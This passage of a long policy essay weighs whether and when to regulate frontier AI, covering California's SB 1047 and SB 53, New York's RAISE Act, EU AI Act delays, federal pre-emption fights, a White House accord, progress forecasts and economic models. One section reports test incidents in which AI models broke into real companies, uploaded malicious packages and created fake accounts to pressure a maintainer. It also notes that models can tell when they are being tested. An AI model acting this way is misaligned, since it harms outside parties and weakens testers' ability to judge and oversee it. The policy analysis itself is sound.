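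Cruz tied the Senate version of the moratorium to federal money, describing it as an optional $500 million programme for states that paused their AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, said it put $42 billion of broadband funding at risk. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from the committee's Democrats, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress as opponents of the moratorium.

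Cruz then agreed a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws. She soon abandoned it, saying Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, the Carnegie Endowment reported. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. But the vote does show that the failure to regulate social media made some senators less willing to wait on AI.

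### The California report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, and two other academic leaders to study how the state should govern frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the results in June 2025. It took no position on any bill but drew lessons from three main historical cases.

The first was the internet. Engineers designed its early protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another, although researchers were warning about weak security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, but policymakers made no structural reforms, and the same weaknesses became part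 of the commercial internet. Bommasani and colleagues put the cost to the United States at millions of dollars a year, but also put consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. Neither figure separates the effect of the early design from that of later mistakes.

The second case was about cigarette companies, which hid their research on the dangers of smoking. In the 1960s they lobbied for a short federal warning on cigarette packets, and weaker federal regulation pre-empted stronger state efforts. The moratorium would also have overridden state laws, but without putting any federal protection in their place.

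The third case was about oil companies and climate change. In 1968 scientists working for the industry's trade association linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Researchers at ExxonMobil later predicted warming fairly accurately, but the company told the public that such projections were uncertain.

None of these is a clear example of an industry saying that its technology was too new to regulate. The early internet was a government project, and its problem was entrenchment. Cigarettes and oil were old products, and their makers argued that the harm was unproven, not that the industry was immature. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a new industry is right to ask for more time. Bommasani and colleagues themselves warned against assuming that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies.

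The report's account of recent AI research is more useful for judging the veto. Bommasani and colleagues found that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown since September 2024, and had continued to grow after they released a draft in March 2025. In April OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. In May Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Other researchers found that models could often tell when someone was testing them, so the tests might understate the risks.

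Most of this evidence came from the companies' own tests, and "could not rule out" is weaker than a finding of danger. But it is roughly the kind that Lofgren had found lacking in 2024, and it appeared within nine months of the veto. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and that governments collect reports of harm.

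### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, used many of these ideas in a new bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June. As passed, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law.

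| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to hold back a dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
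| In force from | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, so it avoids the complaint that it would crush start-ups. Almost all of its requirements are what Casper and colleagues called process rules. A large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and can be fined for breaking it, but the state does not decide whether the plan is good enough.

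The year between the two California bills was arguably well spent, since opponents said in 2024 that standard tests did not exist, and SB 53 does not require any. But SB 53 is also much weaker than the first bill and drops the power to make a company hold back a dangerous model. The difference reflects both better drafting and how hard the industry had fought the first bill. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political committee, Leading the Future, which had more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act.

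### Washington tries again to override the states

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding pre-emption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and Trump urged Congress to act, according to a report by the Center for American Progress. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) also describes this effort. Congress left the provision out, although it had used a defence bill a year earlier to extend the spaceflight ban.

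Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws his administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 still took effect three weeks later.

By 2026, supporters of pre-emption were offering more in return. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September Senate negotiators went further, with a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and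 let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

A power to block models is stronger than anything in SB 53, so some people who opposed the 2025 moratorium might reasonably accept this exchange. But Congress could keep the pre-emption and weaken the duties before the final vote. Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general safety law for frontier AI, and pending bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

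### Europe waits for standards

The European Union had a different timing problem. From 2 August 2026, its AI Act was to require companies that supply or use high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. The law left much of the technical detail to standards, which the European Commission had asked two European standards bodies to finish by April 2025.

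The standards were late. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. Without a standard, a company could still comply, but it would have to work out for itself what the law required and might learn years later that it was wrong. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

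In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. They would begin at the latest on 2 December 2027 for systems such as job screening, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Parliament and national governments preferred certainty, so the law they agreed in 2026 dropped the condition and kept the final dates, a delay of 16 months for the first group and a year for the second.

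This is one of the better arguments for waiting in the history of AI regulation, because the Commission named what was missing and limited the delay. For spaceflight, Congress set end dates but kept extending them, and it never said what evidence would be enough. Still, job applicants will have to wait longer for protection because the people writing the standards missed a deadline, and nobody can be sure the standards will be good. Companies now have a fixed date to prepare for, which gives them a reason to help finish the work.

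The delay applied to the rules on uses of AI, which were the original purpose of the law. The main duties for general-purpose models, including frontier models, had already begun in August 2025 and were not postponed. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

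### September 2026

At a G20 meeting in early September 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, promoted the "Carolina Principles". Governments that sign up agree to use existing law wherever possible and to write new rules only where AI creates a truly new problem. Kratsios said policymakers should not treat every emerging technology as a "first-of-its-kind policy problem", according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. Elon Musk told the meeting that European regulation was holding back technology. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, instead asked governments to establish safety testing.

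Two weeks later, Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were calling for more government oversight, ABC News reported. Trump led the opposition and dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and the House speaker mostly deferred to the White House. Democrats wanted a stronger response, but the divide was not purely partisan. Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, were due to speak at the same AI conference.

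The change was less sudden than it looks. Altman had asked for a licensing agency in 2023, though in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. Musk had supported SB 1047, and his dislike of Europe's rules was consistent with wanting others. Amodei's company had backed SB 53. In September 2026, for the first time, leaders of several competing companies were asking for oversight at the same time, while the federal government told them it was not needed.

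### Models that broke into real systems

One reason for the alarm was a series of incidents during security tests. To test how well their models can hack, developers give them practice targets, usually on an isolated network. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

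People were partly responsible for the mistake, since a model that expects a simulation has some reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. But Anthropic still judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

Other developers had similar problems. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported a case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. ABC News reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI after one of its systems hacked into another AI company on its own.

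In another test that July, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no harm resulted. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so the case is poor evidence of what ordinary users would see.

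In 2024, NetChoice called the harms that worried Wiener "entirely theoretical". These incidents made that harder to say about cyberattacks, though none came close to the mass casualties or $500 million of damage specified in SB 1047. The incidents probably helped to change executives' minds, but the timing does not prove it, and Musk criticised Europe's rules even after Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins.

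The incidents also exposed a gap in SB 53. Its definition of a reportable incident covers catastrophic harm, deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An intrusion that injures nobody may not qualify. Legislators who wanted early warnings may therefore have set the reporting threshold too high.

### Self-interest, and the case for still waiting

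Critics had long suspected that AI companies ask for regulation to protect themselves. In a February 2025 speech that Thierer quotes, Vance said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". That October, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups.

Another suspicion is that companies ask for federal rules mainly to get rid of state ones. OpenAI endorsed federal bills in 2024 while opposing SB 1047, and the Senate draft of 2026 would replace state laws. Asking for a law also carries little risk for a company if Congress is unlikely to pass it. Senator Rick Scott of Florida asked reporters, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing budgets and election security as things Congress had failed to finish.

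One way to judge companies' sincerity is to see whether they support specific binding rules that would burden them. Anthropic's support for SB 53 passes this test only narrowly, because the law mostly required what Anthropic already did. Support for a federal power to block its own models would be much stronger evidence. Even if the companies' motives are mixed, their accounts of break-ins by their own models are hard to explain as marketing, since those accounts embarrassed them and invited investigations.

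Others still think it is better to wait. The economist John Cochrane criticised the Nobel laureates' call for urgent action in July 2026. He had given his reasons in a 2024 essay, *AI, Society, and Democracy*, which argued that nobody foresees the effects of a major technology well enough to regulate them in advance, and that governments do better to fix problems as they appear. He also thought regulators would be open to political abuse.

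Cochrane's argument works well for gradual effects such as changes in employment, where a forecast is likely to be wrong and officials can adjust as they learn. It is less convincing for severe harm that could happen quickly. It also depends on people being able to see problems when they appear, so even someone who accepts the rest of his argument has a reason to require incident reports.

The Carolina Principles also allow for some new rules. Laws against hacking generally apply only to a person who intended or knew about the intrusion. If a model breaks into a company by itself and its developer did not intend this, there may be no one to prosecute under existing law, though the victim could still sue for negligence. This seems to be the kind of novel problem for which Kratsios would allow new law.

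### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling efforts to limit AI a conspiracy, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). A White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

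The accord at first set no deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, covered in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the task force and the six companies agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews, and Reuters gave 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls.

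The companies will therefore have to hire auditors a month before those standards are due. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz objected to SB 1047 partly because auditors would have no standard measures to apply. The administration evidently thought auditors could start without them, which weakens that objection to requiring auditors by law.

None of this is enforceable on its own. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". A company that missed a deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps an angry president, who can hurt it in other ways, for example through government contracts. Other laws might give some of the promises legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices, as it did with privacy policies. If a large developer puts a commitment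 into the safety plan it publishes under SB 53, California can fine it for breaking that commitment. If the administration overrides state laws, as it wishes to, it could therefore remove one of the few ways of enforcing its own accord.

The accord also has the free-rider problem that William Daley admitted existed in privacy self-regulation. Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers build AI models too, but are not among the six companies in the accord. But the administration got six rivals to accept outside auditors within about three months, faster than any legislature had managed. The accord will have been useful without being binding if the auditors find serious problems and the companies fix them, but the government will need a law if a company refuses to act on its auditor's findings.

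### What companies cite when they write to regulators

Many opponents of early AI rules have asked for "evidence-based" policy, so it matters how much evidence businesses provide when the government asks for their views. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments they collected, after removing very short ones, duplicates and material they could not process. They then used a language model to find every source each comment cited.

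Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil-society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was wider for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites.

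Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 56% cited themselves at least once, and 38 organisations, including universities and trade associations, produced 55% of all self-citations.

The results count against the common fear that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical studies. They are also awkward for businesses that demand evidence before anyone regulates. Tran and colleagues call such demands "a potential delay tactic", but they did not test this. They counted citations without assessing the quality of the sources or how each comment used them. A company can also provide valuable evidence about its own costs or products without citing anything. And their business category includes every kind of firm, so the results don't show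 whether the companies that call for evidence are the ones that fail to supply it.

Trade associations cited legal and government sources much more often than individual businesses did. Companies may leave detailed arguments to the associations that represent them. If so, their own comments would make them look less prepared than they are.

### The four predictions for AI so far

Waiting has brought relevant evidence about AI fairly quickly. Between the SB 1047 veto and late 2026, developers reported that their models were becoming more useful to people who wanted to make weapons or attack computer systems, and models broke into real companies. This evidence seems to have changed some decisions, including those of executives who had resisted strict rules. But most of it came from developers' own tests and disclosures, and developers could choose how complete to make them. Standards have arrived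 more slowly than evidence of danger, as Europe found.

Legislators have also passed binding rules, though in weaker forms. California succeeded on its second attempt after dropping the strongest part of the first bill, and New York softened its law before it took effect. Europe's duties for frontier models began on time. Congress has refused to block state laws but has not passed safety rules. Industry opposition does not fully explain the lack of federal rules, because by September 2026 several leading companies were asking for oversight and the president was resisting it. Democratic control of Congress from January may make a law easier to pass, but Trump can still veto it.

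Nobody has traced a mass-casualty event to an AI model, so delay has not yet caused the kind of harm that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Smaller harms are already happening. Bommasani and colleagues listed scams, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent among the risks for which the evidence was already clear. Some victims cannot undo the damage. A law on frontier models would have done little to prevent most of these harms, though, because small and old models can be used to cause them too.

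There is still very little evidence on whether early AI rules do lasting damage. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and requires little beyond what large developers were already doing, so the continued growth of California's AI companies is almost no guide to how they would have fared under SB 1047. Europe's stricter rules for high-risk uses might have provided a better test, but they will not apply until December 2027.

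## How long frontier AI can still be regulated effectively

The European Union, California and New York have passed binding rules for frontier AI developers, so legislators could still regulate the technology in 2026. It is less clear how long they can keep strengthening those rules, or whether they can do so quickly enough to matter. Both depend on how entrenched AI has become and how fast it is improving.

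### How entrenched AI is

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, and includes some items unrelated to AI. A company with a 30-year lease has a strong reason to oppose any rule that could leave the building idle. The spending is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a long pause than to ordinary safety rules, such as a duty to test models or report accidents, which would let the building stay in use.

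More than a billion people now use AI. Facebook took eight years to reach a billion monthly users, while OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, less than three years after its release. Chatbot users are less tied to one product than Facebook's users were, because they don't lose touch with friends when they switch. Businesses that have built software around a particular model would find it harder to switch. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year (Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

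The AI industry's political spending is approaching the cryptocurrency industry's. Leading the Future alone started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. But AI companies are also spending against each other. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

Companies also employ most of the people who understand the technology. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reports that about 70% of new AI PhD graduates go into industry, compared with about 20% two decades ago. It adds that government lawyers are hopelessly outmatched when governments apply existing laws to technology companies.

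Governments have less control over published model weights than over any other part of AI, because a law that restricts new releases cannot recall weights that are already public. The strongest open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so an ability that only a few companies control today may be freely available within a year or so. Theft of the closed models' weights could shorten that time.

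### What still makes regulation possible

Only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, and governments know who they are. The White House needed only six signatures for its accord. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it, but that governments still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is also hard to hide or move.

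These companies all depend on scarce chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of those. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the US government tightened its restrictions, according to AI Forecast Ledger's news digest *The Wire* (2026). But the same digest carried a Bloomberg report that chips banned from export to China had turned up in at least two Chinese data centres. Export controls can make building a frontier model slower and more expensive, but some banned chips still get through. The controls also do little to limit the use of a published model, which needs far fewer chips to run than to train.

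Public opinion favours rules, at least in general. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But Americans have worried about online privacy for decades without getting a federal law, so a large majority in a poll may not be enough to get an AI law passed.

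By September 2026 the AI company leaders Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were also backing calls to slow AI down, perhaps for self-serving reasons, according to *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026). Chesterman is also sceptical, because he thinks technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice. A good test would be whether they support the Senate's plan to let the federal government block unsafe models.

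### How long recent laws took

The two best-documented laws on frontier AI give a rough idea of how long a new one might take. The last column of this table assumes that a legislature introduces a bill in January 2027 and that the bill takes as long as the earlier law did.

| Process | Dates | Months | Duties would begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2025 | 51 | April 2031 |
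| The same law, from Parliament's vote to add foundation models | June 2023 to August 2025 | 26 | March 2029 |
| California, from SB 1047 to SB 53 taking effect | February 2024 to January 2026 | 23 | December 2028 |
| California, SB 53 alone | January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 | January 2028 |

The second row measures the EU's speed more fairly than the first, because the 2021 proposal barely covered foundation models. But the Commission could not fine developers until August 2026, a year after their duties began. SB 53 was quick partly because legislators had already spent a year arguing about SB 1047, and partly because it dropped that bill's most disputed duty.

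Legislators chose some of this delay. The EU gave developers of general-purpose models a year to prepare after the law entered into force. Australia's parliament passed its minimum age for social media in about a week and then gave companies a year to comply. A frightened legislature could put a law into effect faster than any in the table. But the table leaves out the time it takes to agree that a law is needed, which for American privacy law has been 26 years so far.

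### How fast the technology is moving

A two-year delay matters more if AI improves faster during it. Between August and October 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

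The figure is quite uncertain. METR's main calculation puts the current pace at 1.9 times the old one (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster.

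If a new law takes 23 months from the first bill to the first duties, as California's did, and AI improves steadily at twice the old rate, AI would advance in that time as much as it used to in 46 months. At 1.4 times the old rate, the equivalent is 32 months, and at 2.9 times it is 67. Over the 51 months the EU needed, AI improving at twice the old rate would make as much progress as it used to in eight and a half years. In each case, the model that first alarmed legislators would be long out of date by the time the law applied.

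The most urgent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a group whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI rapidly taking over AI research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If the first prediction is right, even a law passed as quickly as SB 53 would take effect after the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives.

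Their main new evidence was the METR assessment. They calculated from it that AI is speeding up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. (If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, the result is about the same.) They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations of recent trends mostly gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their own model, restricted to simulations that matched the speed-up METR had reported, gave a median of February 2027.

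Several of these methods use the same estimates from one company, so they are not independent. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their forecasts also change a lot. In the spring they brought their date for fully automated coding forward by more than a year. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Less than three months later the forecasts changed sharply, because even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. It would be unwise to tie a law to a forecast that can change that much in one quarter.

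However, the group's record does not suggest that it always overestimates progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Most other forecasters underestimated progress by a larger margin.

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median guess among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open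 problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd's comparison is a good reason not to plan a law around the slower forecasts merely because they sound more sober. It does not prove that the next forecasts will also be too slow, since forecasters have seen the recent acceleration and may now overcorrect.

None of these forecasts gives a date after which governments cannot regulate AI. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would still need chips, electricity and permission to operate. But it could develop several generations of models, mostly in private, while a legislature debates one bill. Lifland and colleagues therefore want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Chesterman thinks major changes to international institutions usually require a crisis, although governments agreed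 fairly quickly to protect the ozone layer.

### If people and organisations set the pace

Other researchers think the important deadlines are further away. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may soon discover drugs much faster, for example, but patients will still have to wait for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make trials quicker, rather than treat the current rules as fixed.

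They also doubt that AI's success on well-specified tasks carries over to research. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR's estimate doesn't contradict this, because it is also about well-specified tasks.

Todd's review gives their view some support. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. People badly underestimated what AI could do but judged its economic effects fairly well, as one would expect if organisations are slow to adopt it.

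This suggests that governments have years to write good rules on how employers, hospitals and schools use AI. They can watch the first users and correct mistakes before everyone else follows. The claim that it is too early to regulate is also more reasonable for these rules, because early users will supply evidence that nobody has yet. Slow adoption also slows one kind of entrenchment, since organisations that have not reorganised around AI have less to lose from regulation.

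The argument is weaker for harms that do not depend on wide adoption. Claude models broke into outside companies during tests, and no hospital or school had to adopt them first. A criminal can use a published model on the day it comes out. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they focus more on making society resilient to these harms than on regulating developers. More secure software, for instance, would protect people whichever model an attacker used.

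Resilience also takes time to build. If it depends on slow organisations, as its supporters' argument implies, some of the work has to start before the danger is fully proven. Supporters of fast regulation and supporters of resilience may therefore agree on more than they expect, including the need for early information about what the newest models can do.

### Two economic models of slow and fast adoption

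Economists have also modelled whether society should adopt a technology such as AI slowly while learning about its risks. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), every sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one. The new technology is more productive and improves faster, but it may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster will happen at an unknown time and will do more damage the more productive the technology has become. After a disaster, some sectors will be unable to switch back to the old technology.

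Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that the technology is safe. A sector should adopt it once the extra output is worth the remaining risk of getting stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) gives a formula for this point, which in a slightly simplified form says that a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη[O/r₀ − (1 − δ)N/r₁].

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology. μ is the chance that the new technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The damage from a disaster is δ times N. r₀ is the rate at which people discount the future minus the growth rate of the old technology, and r₁ is the same for the new technology. Dividing a yearly amount by the matching r gives its total value over all future years.

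The left side is the gain from switching now, and the right side is the expected loss from being unable to switch back. With invented values of O = 1, N = 1.2, λ = 0.1, η = 0.5, δ = 2, r₀ = 4% and r₁ = 3%, the gain is 0.2 and the expected loss is 3.25μ, so the sector should switch only if μ, the chance of danger, is below about 6%. If the new technology grows one percentage point faster, so that r₁ is 2%, the limit drops to about 5%. A faster-growing technology would also do more damage to a sector that could not get rid of it, so a better technology can be a reason for more caution. This holds only if the damage is large, because faster growth also increases the gain from switching.

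In the model, AI adoption should start slowly, with the safest sectors first, and usually speed up later. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly because they ignore some of the damage to others. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the remedy as a tax on machine learning combined with sector-specific restrictions. The tax alone is generally not enough, because a rate that is right for a film studio may be far too low for a power grid.

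The result depends mostly on η. If every sector can switch back immediately, η and the right side are both zero, and society should adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's basic model, people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few of them use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans assumed instead that regulators learn mainly from real use. Slow adoption then slows learning, and he found that society should often adopt AI faster to discover the harms and respond to them. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can easily stop using AI.

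Suppose a technology does 10 units of harm a year when everyone uses it, and regulators notice the harm after a year. If only a tenth of people use it, it does 1 unit of harm a year, but regulators may take ten years to notice. The total harm before anyone acts is 10 units in both cases, and slower adoption also delays the benefits. This reasoning holds only if harm adds up gradually. If the first serious accident could be a catastrophe, exposing more people to the risk is a bad way to learn about it.

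Another paper by Gans, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models a choice between two lines of research when nobody is sure which will do harm. It finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards works better in many situations than restricting them in advance. Liability also has drawbacks. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2022 that patenting of medical implants fell by about a third when suppliers faced a greater risk of being sued. A company also cannot fully compensate the victims of a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

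The two economic arguments therefore apply to different parts of AI. A company that puts a chatbot on its website can remove it the same day and will learn mostly from customers' complaints, much as Gans assumes. A developer that publishes the weights of a model able to help build a weapon cannot take them back, which is closer to what worries Acemoglu and Lensman. Frontier models that stay on a company's own computers are in between. The company can withdraw them and can learn a lot by testing them or releasing them to a few users first, although the break-ins showed that tests can also do harm.

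### Rules that legislators can correct

If the right time to act is this uncertain, it makes sense to choose rules that are easy to change. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) names flexible regulation as one way out of the Collingridge dilemma, because regulators can adapt it as they learn. Four designs are meant to provide this flexibility.

A sunset clause limits how long a mistaken rule can last. If fears about frontier AI prove wrong, companies pay for compliance for a few years and the rule lapses, unless its supporters get it extended. Congress repeatedly extended the ban on passenger-safety rules for spaceflight, which also had an end date. If the fears prove right, the rule may expire just when it is needed. A three-year law in force from January 2028 would end in January 2031. Opponents, who would have had three more years to raise money, could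 let it lapse by blocking a vote to renew it, which is much easier in Congress than passing a repeal.

If regulators can update a threshold themselves, changing it doesn't require a vote by the legislature. The European Commission can change the computing threshold above which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. In California, a state department can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, and the legislature has to enact them. If most large models turn out to be safe, a regulator can raise the threshold to exempt them, as the National Institutes of Health exempted most research with weakened bacteria. Until then, a growing company can't be sure whether the rules will apply to it. A threshold based on computing power will also miss a dangerous model that was trained with less than that amount. And regulators can update a threshold only while they are able to act, an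 ability that an agency can lose altogether, as the Federal Election Commission has.

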